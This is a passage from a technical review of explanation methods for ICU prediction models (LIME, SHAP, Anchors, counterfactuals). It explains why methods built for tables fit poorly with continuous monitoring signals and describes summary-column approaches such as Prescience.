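# Explaining ICU Predictions over Time: Why Methods Made for Tables Fall Short and What Monitoring Signals Require

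## ICU monitoring data, rolling predictions and what an explanation has to answer

An intensive care unit (ICU) treats patients who have, or may soon develop, life-threatening organ failure. Bedside monitors track their vital signs continuously, and staff record blood tests, examinations and every drug given. Researchers train machine-learning models on these records to predict death, kidney injury, sepsis (organ failure triggered by infection) or circulatory failure, so that treatment can start earlier. Explanation methods try to show why a model gave a patient a high risk, since many of the models are too complex to understand by inspection. Most of the widely used methods treat the input as a fixed list of separate values, like one row of a spreadsheet, but ICU signals run for days, and a model may issue a new prediction every few minutes.

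The case for such models is that more data reach the bedside than staff can take in. Hyland, Faltys and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure*, warn of data overload and of change blindness, the failure to notice that something has changed. Ordinary monitor alarms do not help much, since each compares a single measurement with a threshold. They are often nonspecific, and staff who hear too many tire of responding. A model that combines many variables can do better, but the reason for its alarm is harder to see than the reason for a threshold alarm.

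### What an ICU records, and how often

Waveforms are the most frequently sampled data. They record the heart's electrical activity, the pressure inside an artery, breathing, and the pulse, which a finger clip detects with light. *MIMIC-III Waveform Database* (Moody, Moody and colleagues, 2020) provides up to eight waveforms at once from ICUs in Boston, each at 125 samples a second. The same recordings include vital signs, such as heart rate and oxygen saturation, once a second or once a minute. Software in the monitor computes most vital signs from the waveforms, with exceptions such as blood pressure from an arm cuff. The cuff takes a reading only when it inflates, so *MIMIC-IV Waveform Database* (Moody, Hao and colleagues, 2022) lists cuff pressures among the irregular data.

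Common prediction benchmarks use less frequent measurements. *HiRID-ICU-Benchmark* (Yèche, Kuznetsova and colleagues, 2021) uses Swiss data in which most vital signs are recorded every two minutes and laboratory values every couple of hours at best. Urine output is recorded only when someone measures it. Drugs and ventilator settings enter the record at irregular times, when staff give or change them.

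The gaps carry information too. Some only mean that a monitor was disconnected. Others reflect a decision, because doctors order tests when they are worried. *MILM* (2026), a paper on language models for irregular time series, gives increasingly frequent laboratory tests as a possible sign of worsening health. *Preserving Informative Presence*, a study of a hospital early warning score, measured how much knowing whether tests were ordered improved predictions. A model with five vital signs and age reached an AUROC of 0.831. (The AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random case with the event above a random case without it; 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.) Adding a yes-or-no entry for whether anyone had ordered laboratory tests, but not the results, raised the AUROC to 0.849.

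It is less clear how far one can rely on such patterns. *A Statistical Approach for Modeling Irregular Multivariate Time Series with Missing Observations* (2026) found that missingness alone strongly predicts sepsis in one public dataset, but the pattern did not hold in three others. In *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, Pike (2026) trained models on 7,762 patients from one Boston hospital and tested them on 43,878 patients from 204 others. Summaries of how each variable had changed over 48 hours gave an AUROC of 0.819, compared with 0.790 for the latest values alone. Adding features for the timing and frequency of measurements brought no clear further improvement (0.818), although these features had helped with later patients at the original hospital. Models trained on the many-hospital data kept the benefit of these features when tested on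 the Boston patients, so variety in the training data may matter. A model may therefore rely on the fact that someone ordered a test, and this may be the part that fails at the next hospital. An explanation that can only point to measured values will not show that reliance.

### From a row to a grid

Most models need all of this in one shape, and the usual choice is a grid with $T$ time steps and $D$ variables,

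$$X = (x_{t,d}) \in \mathbb{R}^{T \times D},$$

where $x_{t,d}$ is the value of variable $d$ at step $t$. One such value, say the blood pressure at 02:05, is a *reading*. With invented numbers, ten minutes of a night might look like this:

| Time | Heart rate (per min) | Mean arterial pressure (mmHg) | Lactate (mmol/l) | Noradrenaline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | 96 | 71 | 1.8 (measured 00:40) | none |
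| 02:05 | 98 | 69 | 1.8 (measured 00:40) | none |
| 02:10 | 104 | 64 | 1.8 (measured 00:40) | started |

Lactate is a blood marker that rises when tissues get too little oxygen, and noradrenaline is a drug that raises blood pressure. The repeated lactate value comes from forward filling, which copies the last known value into the blanks. Yèche and colleagues build their grid this way, with five-minute steps over at most seven days, so $T$ is 2,016. *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (Yadav and Subbian, 2025) uses 231 variables from the same benchmark, which makes 465,696 readings for one stay.

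In *An Empirical Comparison of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods for Clinical Data*, Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues (2022) averaged each variable over the first 24 hours to predict recovery from brain injury, so each patient became a single row with one number per variable. Shuffling the columns of such a table loses no information, but shuffling the time steps of a grid can turn a lactate that rose from 2 to 4 into one that fell from 4 to 2, which has the same average and the opposite meaning. Neighbouring readings of one variable also tend to be nearly equal, which is called *autocorrelation*. Forward filling makes them identical by repeating the last value until a new one arrives. If the laboratory measures lactate every two hours, each blood test fills 24 consecutive cells of a five-minute grid, and a method that scores cells one by one has to divide the credit for one test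 among 24 copies.

Grids with coarser time steps can also be mostly empty. *SLICES* (Ill, Proios and colleagues, 2026) uses 24 hourly steps and 84 variables, and only 10.7 to 15.3 percent of the cells contain a measurement. It fills the rest with zeros, which stand for the average value after rescaling, and gives the model a second grid of ones and zeros that marks the real measurements. The second grid records whether a variable was measured in a given hour but not how many times.

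### One prediction per stay, or one every five minutes

In the benchmark of Yèche and colleagues, a model predicts death in the ICU once per patient, 24 hours after admission. For circulatory failure, the model makes a *rolling prediction*. Every five minutes, unless the patient is already in failure, it estimates whether failure will begin within the next 12 hours. Failure is defined as a lactate above 2 mmol/l together with either a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg or any drug that supports the circulation. The training data contain 10,525 labels for mortality and 14.12 million for circulatory failure, and 4.3 percent of the circulatory failure labels are positive.

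Kim, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *DeltaSHAP*, write such a model as a function of the most recent $W$ steps:

$$p_t = f(X_{t-W+1:t}).$$

At the next step, the window moves forward by one, dropping the oldest readings and adding new ones, and the function returns a new risk, which can have its own explanation. If an explanation scores each reading, one prediction needs up to $T \times D$ scores and a whole stay up to $T \times T \times D$, as Yadav and Subbian point out. With their grid, that is about 939 million scores for one patient and one outcome, even though two neighbouring windows of length $W$ share $W-1$ steps.

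Turning a stream of predicted risks into alarms requires a rule for when to raise one. The earlier system by Hyland and colleagues, which predicts failure within 8 hours rather than 12, raises an alarm when the risk passes a threshold and then silences further alarms for 30 minutes. At the reported setting, it caught 90 percent of failures, 81.8 percent of them more than two hours ahead.

### The models behind the predictions

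Gradient-boosted trees add up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the trees before it. They take a single row of values as input, so researchers give them the current values or summaries of each variable's past, such as its minimum, maximum and mean. XGBoost and LightGBM are the usual programs.

Recurrent networks process the grid in time order. At each step they combine the new readings with an internal state, a list of numbers that carries information from earlier steps. LSTM and GRU are the standard designs, and the variant GRU-D also uses which values are missing.

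Transformers connect the steps of a sequence directly and learn how much weight to give each connection. For rolling predictions, designers block connections to later steps so that the model cannot use future data in its forecast. Transformers can also work without a regular time grid. *TWICE* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns the record into a sequence of time-stamped events, uses the model to simulate 50 possible futures, and estimates the risk of an event as the share of those futures that contain it.

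No type of model performs best on every task. For circulatory failure, Yèche and colleagues measured the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is higher when a larger share of alarms is correct. On their scale of 0 to 100, where guessing would score about 4, LightGBM using only the current values reached 38.9, the best recurrent network 36.8 and the transformer 35.2. Yadav and Subbian later reported 68.1 with a small transformer variant, on a somewhat different set of predictions. In the comparison by Ill and colleagues, GRU-D was best for death within the next day, XGBoost for kidney injury, and a transformer with prior training on unlabelled records narrowly best for death in hospital. Lyu and colleagues found that, across 19 tasks, their event model was about level with the best of 144 supervised configurations (a mean AUROC of 0.836 against 0.834), which was again boosted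 trees on summaries. An explanation method that works for only one type of model therefore excludes serious candidates for bedside use.

### Public datasets and the SOFA score

Nearly all research on explaining ICU predictions uses a few public datasets. The descriptions below come from Yèche and colleagues for MIMIC-III and PhysioNet 2019, Lyu and colleagues for eICU, and the PhysioNet data repository for HiRID. The size of MIMIC-IV comes from Brown University's *mimic iv* page.

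| Dataset | Origin | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | one hospital in Boston | about 40,000 ICU stays; vital signs hourly at best |
| MIMIC-IV (version 3.1) | the same hospital, 2008–2022 | 94,458 ICU stays of 65,366 people |
| eICU | 208 US hospitals, 2014–2015 | more than 200,000 ICU stays |
| HiRID | Bern University Hospital, 2008–2016 | almost 34,000 admissions; an entry every two minutes |
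| PhysioNet 2019 | a public research challenge | data for one task, early prediction of sepsis |

MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV overlap, as Pike notes, so a result that holds in both is weaker confirmation than it looks.

Long before these models, clinicians summed up a patient's state with the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which gives 0 to 4 points to each of six systems: brain, lungs, circulation, liver, kidneys and blood clotting. Lobo, Roepke and colleagues (2025) stress in *Using the SOFA 2.0 score* that its designers meant it to describe organ failure, not to predict it. The first update in 30 years, SOFA-2, appeared in 2025. In *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score*, Ranzani, Singer and colleagues drew on 3.34 million patient encounters and reported an AUROC of 0.79 for the new score on the first ICU day, against 0.77 for the old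 one. SOFA needs no separate explanation, since anyone can look up how many points each system received.

### Kinds of explanation

An *attribution* gives each input, or group of inputs, a score for how much it contributed to a prediction. LIME and Shapley values are the best-known methods. For the patient in the small grid above, an attribution might assign most of the risk to the arterial pressure at 02:10. A rule is a condition, such as pressure below 65 and heart rate above 100, under which the prediction would very probably stay the same whatever the other inputs were. Anchors is a method for finding such rules. An explanation by example shows earlier patients whom the model treats as similar. A counterfactual is a small change to the input that would have changed the prediction, such as a pressure of 72 instead of 64.

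All of these can be *local*, meaning they concern one prediction, whereas a *global* explanation describes the model over many patients. Hyland and colleagues ranked the variables in their system by the average size of their attributions, and lactate came first and mean arterial pressure second. This ranking is useful to whoever approves the system, but a nurse cannot use it to find out why the alarm sounded for a particular patient.

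*Faithfulness* is how well an explanation matches what the model computes. Nayebi and colleagues use "fidelity" for much the same idea. *Plausibility* is how well the explanation matches what clinicians expect, whether or not the model works that way. Suppose a model raises the risk mainly because someone ordered a lactate test. The correct explanation, "lactate was ordered," sounds odd, and most doctors would be satisfied with "lactate is high," which misdescribes the model. Asking clinicians whether an explanation makes sense measures plausibility, so it can miss an unfaithful explanation.

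### What staff ask of an alert

Suppose the alert sounds at 02:10. The nurse will want to know which variable caused it and when that variable changed, because a pressure that dropped in the last five minutes calls for a different response from one that has drifted down since midnight. A list of variables without times cannot distinguish the two, and it doesn't show that the lactate value in the grid is an hour and a half old.

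The direction of an attribution also matters, but it can be hard to interpret. Noradrenaline raises blood pressure, yet its appearance in the record may raise the predicted risk, because doctors give it to patients whose circulation is failing. A positive attribution for a drug therefore does not mean that the drug does harm. Lyu and colleagues saw something similar in their event model. When they looked at forecasts of the values that a treatment is supposed to correct, entering the opposite treatment in the record moved the forecast in the same direction as entering the right one.

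An explanation also has to address how the prediction has changed. Kim and colleagues give the example of a 40 percent risk of sepsis, which is good news if the risk was 70 percent before and alarming if it was 10 percent. Most attribution methods explain the current 40 percent and would need a further step to explain the change from the earlier risk.

Finally, the recorded value may be wrong. Hyland and colleagues ran separate clean-up algorithms for individual variables to remove implausible values before training. Yèche and colleagues found that the first entry for running totals such as urine output was timestamped noon by default, sometimes well before the patient had arrived. A shifted sensor can also produce the same 64 mmHg reading as a failing heart. An explanation that attributes the whole alert to that reading would be faithful to the model in both cases, but the nurse would still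 have to check the pressure trace and the patient to find out what caused the reading.

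## Why explanation methods assume a table

One way to find out how much a pressure reading of 64 mmHg contributed to an alarm is to remove the reading, run the model again and compare the two predicted risks. Many explanation methods are more elaborate versions of this experiment. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) identified 26 methods that simulate removing inputs, including LIME and SHAP. They differ in what they put in place of the missing input, which output they examine (such as one prediction or the error over a whole dataset) and how they turn the results into scores. Removing an input is easy in a table, because every column has a name and a program can overwrite one without changing the rest, but it is much less clear what it means to remove a reading from a signal.

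### Partial dependence plots

The simplest version comes from the paper that introduced gradient-boosted trees. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, wanted to see how a model's output varies with one input when many others also affect it. To draw the curve for mean arterial pressure, a program takes every patient in the training table, overwrites the pressure with 50, keeps all the other values and averages the model's predictions. It then does the same with 60, 70 and so on. If $x_S$ is the chosen input and $x_{i,C}$ are the other values of patient $i$, the curve is

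$$\bar f_S(x_S) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x_S,\, x_{i,C}).$$

A partial dependence plot is a global explanation. Friedman recommended it for one or two inputs at a time because people can't read a plot of many more. The curve fully describes an input's effect only if that effect adds to, or multiplies, the combined effect of the other inputs.

Overwriting can create patients who don't exist, such as one with a pressure of 50 who is otherwise healthy. Friedman considered averaging only over patients who really have a pressure near 50. But those patients also differ in other ways. Many receive noradrenaline, so the curve could slope even if the model did not use pressure. He accepted some unrealistic combinations of values so that the curve would show how the model uses pressure.

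Overwriting one column and leaving the rest unchanged is a reasonable compromise when the columns have little to do with each other. It works poorly for pressures recorded at 02:00, 02:05 and 02:10, because overwriting only the last one produces sudden jumps that may never have appeared in the model's training data. It is also unclear which of 2,016 time steps to plot.

### LIME

A nurse needs an explanation for one patient. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which imitates the complex model in the neighbourhood of a single case with a model simple enough to read. It chooses

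$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g).$$

Here $f$ is the complex model and $g$ a candidate from a class $G$ of simple ones. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ reproduces $f$ near the case $x$, the weight $\pi_x$ makes close neighbours count for more, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity. In the usual linear version the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{z,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2,$$

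where $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros that marks which parts of the input are present and $z$ is the corresponding full input. In a text the parts are words. In a picture they are patches of similar pixels, which LIME switches off by painting them grey.

Columns of numbers have no such switch. The solution in the public LIME software, as Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, describe it, is to cut the columns into bins:

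1. Divide each column into four bins with about equal numbers of training patients.
2. Create artificial patients by picking a bin at random in every column separately and drawing a value from it.
3. Write a 1 for each column in which the artificial patient falls into the same bin as the real one, and a 0 for each of the others.
4. Run the model on the artificial patients and give each a weight of $\exp(-k/2\nu^2)$, where $k$ is the number of zeros and $\nu$ sets the width of the neighbourhood.
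5. Fit a linear regression of the predictions on the ones and zeros.

The coefficients are the explanation. One might show that a pressure in the lowest bin raises the risk by eight points. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that if the model is linear, the explanation is proportional to the model's coefficients, and inputs that the model doesn't use get a score of zero apart from sampling noise. For models that divide patients into boxes, as decision trees do, they found artefacts that can mislead. They also showed that the explanation depends only on which bins the patient falls into, so it hardly changes while the pressure stays inside a bin but can change completely when the pressure crosses a boundary.

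LIME needs a fixed list of named inputs, and its table version draws each one separately. If every time step counts as a column, an artificial patient may have pressures of 64, 110 and 45 within ten minutes. The linear formula also adds up separate effects, so it cannot represent a fall in pressure as a relation between two readings. It can only assign one effect to the earlier reading being high and another to the later one being low. Ribeiro and colleagues noted a similar limit for pictures. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as retro, no list of present and absent patches can explain the label, because the tone belongs to the whole photograph.

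### Shapley values and SHAP

LIME's weights are a matter of judgement. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposes a principled replacement based on Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a joint gain among the players who produced it. In SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), the players are the model's inputs, and an input's *Shapley value* is its average effect on the output over all orders in which inputs could be added.

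Suppose a model estimates a risk of 10 percent when it knows neither heart rate nor blood pressure, 20 percent with heart rate alone, 25 percent with blood pressure alone and 45 percent with both. There are two possible orders:

| Order of adding | Points from heart rate | Points from blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate, then pressure | 20 − 10 = 10 | 45 − 20 = 25 |
| Pressure, then heart rate | 45 − 25 = 20 | 25 − 10 = 15 |
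| Average | **15** | **20** |

The two values add up to 35, which is exactly the rise from 10 to 45 percent. On their own the inputs would contribute only 10 and 15 points. The other 10 points arise because the combination is worse than its parts, and the averaging splits them evenly. For $n$ inputs the formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

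where $N$ is the set of all inputs and $v(S)$ is the output when the model knows only the inputs in $S$. With two inputs, both weights are one half.

Lundberg and Lee showed that only these values satisfy three conditions at once. The scores add up to the prediction (together with the starting value), an absent input scores zero, and an input's score never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more. They also showed that LIME's regression returns Shapley values if one drops the penalty and gives each sample with $s$ of the $n$ inputs switched on the weight

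$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)}.$$

This version, Kernel SHAP, gives most weight to samples with nearly all or nearly none of the inputs.

The example took "20 percent with heart rate alone" for granted, but to compute it, someone has to decide what the model receives in place of the blood pressure. Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the average prediction over cases that share the known values, here all patients with this heart rate. Since that average is difficult to estimate, they allow a shortcut that treats the inputs as independent and fills in blood pressures from patients with any heart rate. A simpler shortcut inserts the average blood pressure as the *baseline*, the value that stands in for an absent input. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out that averaging over matching patients gives the same result as averaging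 over arbitrary ones only if the inputs are independent. They conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions and that researchers should report theirs along with the scores.

This choice matters a great deal when values are autocorrelated. Suppose forward filling has copied a lactate result into the next time step, and a model uses only the later of the two cells. The predicted risk is 10 percent on average and 20 percent with this lactate result. If the calculation treats the cells as independent, the later cell gets all 10 percentage points and the earlier one gets none. If it averages over matching patients, each cell gets 5 points because knowing either value reveals the other. Covert and colleagues defend averaging over matching patients as the only approach consistent with the axioms of probability. Friedman's 2001 objection still applies, however, because this approach credits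 a cell that the model never uses, which is hard to call faithful. When a model does use both cells, treating them as independent requires predictions on pairs of lactate values that forward filling could not have produced.

The orders used in the averaging are unrelated to the order of events. In half of them, the 02:10 reading enters before the 02:00 reading. This doesn't matter for age and sodium, but it does for a signal. *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2021) points out that the explanation loses the time ordering, although the network still receives its readings in sequence. The paper gives the example of an imaginary trading model that sells just after a price peak. Recognising a peak takes three consecutive prices, so none of the three is a reason to sell by itself.

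Exact calculation is also infeasible for a general model on a long record. The number of subsets doubles with every added input. For the 465,696 readings in Yadav and Subbian's grid, that number has about 140,000 digits, so programs have to sample subsets instead.

### Anchors

A list of weights does not tell its reader how far it applies. In a film review, "not" counts in favour when "bad" follows and against when "good" follows. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, therefore replaced the weights with rules. A rule $A$ is an anchor for the case $x$ if it holds for $x$ and its precision reaches a threshold $\tau$, which they set at 0.95:

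$$\mathrm{prec}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{D(z\mid A)}\bigl[\mathbf{1}_{f(z)=f(x)}\bigr] \geq \tau.$$

$D$ is a distribution of altered inputs, and $D(z\mid A)$ is the part where the rule holds. Precision is the share of altered cases satisfying the rule that keep the original prediction. Coverage, $\mathrm{cov}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{D(z)}[A(z)]$, is the share of all altered cases to which the rule applies. The method searches for the rule with the most coverage among those that are sufficiently precise.

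In its basic form, the search starts with an empty rule and tries adding each possible condition. It keeps the one that raises the estimated precision most and repeats until the threshold is met. For a model of bad loans, a credit score of at most 649 was enough as the only condition in some cases. To test a rule on a table, the program holds the columns in the rule fixed and copies all the others from a single other case. The copied values therefore fit each other, whereas the values in LIME's artificial patients may not.

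Anchors is limited on monitoring data because the conditions in its rules can only test whether a column is above or below a threshold. A rule can include "pressure now at most 65", but it can include "pressure has dropped by 7 mmHg in ten minutes" or "pressure has stayed below 65 for half an hour" only if someone has already computed a column for it. A rule about individual time steps also fits only one alignment, so the same drop five minutes earlier falls in different columns and needs a different rule. In the brain injury comparison by Nayebi and colleagues, Anchors was the easiest method to understand, but they could apply it only to the averaged table and not to the signals.

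### Counterfactual examples

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, had in mind people who face automated decisions, such as an applicant who learns that a higher income would have secured the loan. To find the smallest change that produces a different outcome, they solve

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x').$$

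The first term pulls the prediction for the altered case $x'$ towards the desired output $y'$, and the second keeps $x'$ close to the original $x$. In practice a program raises $\lambda$ in steps until the prediction is close enough to the target.

The result depends heavily on the distance $d$. Wachter and colleagues tried several on a network that predicts law students' grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam and race. With ordinary squared distance, the search mostly altered the earlier grades, simply because their scale is narrower than that of the exam. It also proposed impossible values for race, such as 0.3 where the data allow only 0 and 1. They settled on

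$$d(x,x') = \sum_{k} \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k},$$

where $\mathrm{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation of column $k$, a measure of how much the column usually varies. This distance favours changing a few columns and leaving the others alone. With it, earlier grades stayed as they were. (The impossible race values needed a separate fix, in which the program tried 0 and 1 in turn.) On a table of eight variables for diabetes risk, the explanations became short enough to print as a sentence: one woman would have had a score of 0.51 if her insulin level had been 154.3.

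Wachter and colleagues admit that their method treats the variables as independent. They defend this partly by arguing that a realistic causal model of age, pregnancies and body mass index would be very hard to build and to explain to lay people. That is a good defence for a loan applicant who wants to check the data for errors, but it is weaker at the bedside. The smallest change that cancels an alarm may be to raise the 02:10 pressure from 64 to 72 and keep everything else, including the noradrenaline that staff started at 02:10. But they might never have started it if the pressure had been 72. Wachter and colleagues saw this kind of problem in pictures, where tiny changes can flip a prediction and make the image unrealistic. They wrote that highly structured data needed more research before anyone could rely on counterfactuals there.

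### What kept the tabular form in use

Crabbé and van der Schaar suggest that time series received little attention because researchers wanted methods that work with any model. The LIME paper argues for such methods on the grounds that they need only inputs and outputs, so people can use them to compare rival models and apply them to models not yet invented. However, these methods cannot use anything specific to one design, such as the internal state of a recurrent network. A list of separate values is about the only format that trees, networks and future models have in common.

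Tree models, and with them tabular data, gained a further advantage because their explanations could be computed quickly. In *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), Lundberg, Erion and colleagues found a way to compute exact Shapley values for trees in polynomial time, so the computing time no longer doubles with every added input. One of their datasets held 10,745 visits by patients with chronic kidney disease and 333 columns. They estimated that general-purpose sampling would need almost two days of processor time to produce usable scores on these data, and more than three years to score pairs of inputs. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) reduced the exact computation to linear time. The arithmetic is exact, but the scores still depend on how the program handles absent inputs, and the 2019 software offers two ways to handle them.

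Boosted trees perform competitively in ICU benchmarks, so a hospital team can have both a strong model and fast explanations if it first turns the signals into columns. Lundberg and colleagues said that trees do best on tables whose columns are individually meaningful and lack strong structure in time or space. On all three of their medical datasets, boosted trees beat both neural networks and linear models. But fast SHAP for trees came after SHAP itself, so it better explains why the tabular form lasted than why it arose.

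Clinicians were also used to working with columns. A SOFA score is a row of six numbers, and Wachter and colleagues compare their counterfactuals to the way doctors already talk about risk factors, such as a body mass index above 40. Such scores probably helped column-by-column explanations gain acceptance in hospitals more than they shaped the methods, which computer scientists designed for general use.

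Explanation methods also favoured short lists of named items because they are easier to read. Ribeiro and colleagues argued in the LIME paper that no user can make sense of a prediction when hundreds or thousands of inputs contribute to it, even if the user can see every weight. They capped the number of items at $K$, using ten patches for images. For much the same reason, the anchors method favours short rules, and the distance measure of Wachter and colleagues favours few changes. A cap works well when each item is a different fact about the patient, but on a five-minute grid all ten items could be copies of one blood test result.

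### Most of the methods did not start with tables

Of the five methods here, only partial dependence plots and counterfactual examples were first demonstrated mainly on tables. Crabbé and van der Schaar trace saliency methods, which highlight the inputs that matter for a prediction, to image classification. The LIME paper demonstrated its method on text and images, and Garreau and von Luxburg note that the version for tables came with the software. The Anchors paper covers translation and photographs as well as tables. Kim and colleagues, who work on patient monitoring, describe the general-purpose methods as validated mainly in computer vision.

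Di Martino and Delmastro (2022), in *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications*, argue that researchers have neglected tables as well as time series. In their survey of health applications, images and text are the reference cases. They consider several existing methods unsuitable for tables, because columns can interact and because a table mixes continuous measurements with categories. Crabbé and van der Schaar agree that time series have been neglected, but they count tables, along with images, among the data that most methods have focused on. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, since Di Martino and Delmastro themselves call the game-theory approach behind SHAP very suitable for tabular data.

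These methods assume that one can remove or change inputs separately and still have a sensible case to show the model. Tables largely meet this assumption, although changing age and number of pregnancies separately can produce an implausible patient. Pictures meet it less well, and the workarounds can be strange. To test an anchor for "beagle", Ribeiro and colleagues pasted parts of the dog onto other photographs, which produced beagles under water and in the sky. Still, a person can look at the patch that determined the prediction and see whether it shows a dog.

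Because signals are autocorrelated, removing a single reading takes away very little information and leaves a sequence that a real patient would be unlikely to produce. Signals also have no obvious neutral value to replace a reading with, like grey in an image. A heart rate of zero means cardiac arrest and an average heart rate is a healthy finding, so neither can represent "unknown". The change from one reading to the next is often what matters clinically, and no single input contains it. *TIMING* (2025), a paper on attributions for time series, likewise criticizes general methods for treating observations as independent when their meaning depends on order and history.

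Experiments so far give this argument only modest support. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) scored methods on artificial tasks with known correct explanations. The methods' explanations were generally closer to the correct answer on tables than on images or time series. On tables, two methods came very close to the optimum and Kernel SHAP did slightly worse, whereas on time series no method came close to the correct distribution of importance. The researchers attributed the better results on tables to the lower complexity of the task, which has little to do with separability. LIME, which treats inputs as separate, was also among the best methods on the time series, so such methods do not necessarily fail on every signal. Settling the question would require tables and signals of equal size that differ only in the dependence between inputs.

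Available software spreads the assumption whether or not it fits. *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification* (2026), a systematic review, found five frameworks presented as supporting time series, in addition to the one known in 2022. Only a small fraction of their methods were made for time series. Two of the frameworks, Quantus and tsCaptum, have no such methods and reuse ones from other kinds of data, often without an explicit check that these suit a signal.

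## First view: summarise or flatten the signals and keep the table methods

One way around these difficulties is to convert the signals into an ordinary table. Summarising reduces each signal to a few numbers, such as the last value, the minimum and the slope over six hours, and puts each number in its own column. Flattening is cruder and puts every reading in its own column. Either way, SHAP and the other table methods work without modification.

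### The case for summary columns

A doctor can check "lowest platelet count in the first day" against the chart and discuss it with colleagues, so an importance score for it needs little explanation. *Early prognostication for ICU patients with combined respiratory and circulatory failure* (2026) used boosted trees to predict death in patients who needed both a ventilator and drugs to support the circulation. The three most influential columns according to SHAP were much the same as an intensive care doctor could have listed: the lowest score on the Glasgow Coma Scale (a bedside test of consciousness), age and the lowest platelet count.

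Summary columns can also describe more than levels. Hyland and colleagues built a warning system for circulatory failure and computed each variable's current value, summaries over several time spans, history of instability and measurement frequency. They also added shapelets, short characteristic patterns that a program looks for in the signal, which brought the total to 5,278 columns. Because some columns recorded measurement frequency, SHAP could attribute part of a prediction to someone having ordered a test. For mean arterial pressure, summaries of the past ranked above the current value.

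The columns also predict well. With the top 500, Hyland and colleagues reached an AUPRC of 46.7 percent, compared with 25.4 percent for a decision tree that used only the latest pressure, lactate and drug dose. A smaller table of 176 columns from 17 variables did nearly as well, at 45.4 percent. The team chose boosted trees after comparing several model types, including deep networks. In 2026, *Responsible AI for Sepsis Prediction* likewise found that boosted trees predicted septic shock better than deep networks, with an AUROC of 0.950.

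Exact Shapley values are also quick to compute for tree models. However, they are exact only in how they divide credit among the columns, and an accurate score for a poorly chosen column is still of little use.

### Prescience: explaining the risk of low blood oxygen during surgery

During an operation, the monitor shows a fall in blood oxygen only after the fall has begun. *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2017) describes Prescience, a system that predicts whether oxygen saturation will drop to 92 percent or lower within the next five minutes. The researchers used minute-by-minute records of 53,126 procedures at two hospitals, with about 8 million time points for training.

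Prescience summarises each signal with averages in which older readings count for less. If the weight of a reading halves every $h$ minutes, the average at time $t$ is

$$m_h(t) = \frac{\sum_{s \le t} 2^{-(t-s)/h}\, x_s}{\sum_{s \le t} 2^{-(t-s)/h}},$$

where $x_s$ is the reading at time $s$. The half-lives were six seconds, one minute and five minutes. Other columns held the recent variance of each signal, fading totals of each drug and fixed facts such as age and diagnosis, which made 3,905 columns in all.

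To explain a prediction, the program treats all the columns from one signal as a single player in the Shapley calculation. The anaesthetist therefore sees one score for oxygen saturation instead of four. The scores $\phi_g$ of these groups add up on a logarithmic scale, so they become factors that multiply when expressed as odds:

$$\frac{\text{current odds}}{\text{typical odds}} = \prod_g e^{\phi_g}.$$

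In one example, factors of 0.75, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.9 multiplied to give 2.4 times the normal odds, and the listed reasons included a small breath volume and a high body mass index. Prescience estimated its Shapley values by sampling, which took less than five seconds, because the exact algorithm for trees did not yet exist. The display can also place the explanations for successive time points side by side. In one recorded operation, this showed that a sudden rise in risk came from the breath volume, and the patient's oxygen then fell.

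Five anaesthetists tested Prescience on replayed operations. At 523 moments during surgery, they estimated the risk of a drop in the next five minutes, and for about half of these moments they also saw its risk estimate and explanation. Nobody judged the same moment twice. Their AUROC was 0.66 without help and 0.78 with it, while Prescience alone reached 0.81. For 198 predictions made before surgery, the corresponding figures were 0.60, 0.76 and 0.83.

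The improvement is large, but the experiment cannot show how much of it came from the explanations, because no anaesthetist saw the risk without an explanation. The anaesthetists may simply have moved their estimates towards the system's number. When they departed from it, they were more likely to be wrong than right. The test was also artificial, because about a third of the moments preceded a drop and Lundberg and colleagues left out borderline cases. They called for trials during live operations. When the journal version appeared in 2018, the team still planned to refine the system and its interface before hospitals could use it (University of Washington, 2018).

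### Two recent ICU systems

The approach remains common. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* (Wang, Song and Wang, 2026) describes SHAP as the dominant explanation method in its field, but adds that prediction models are still largely unused at the bedside.

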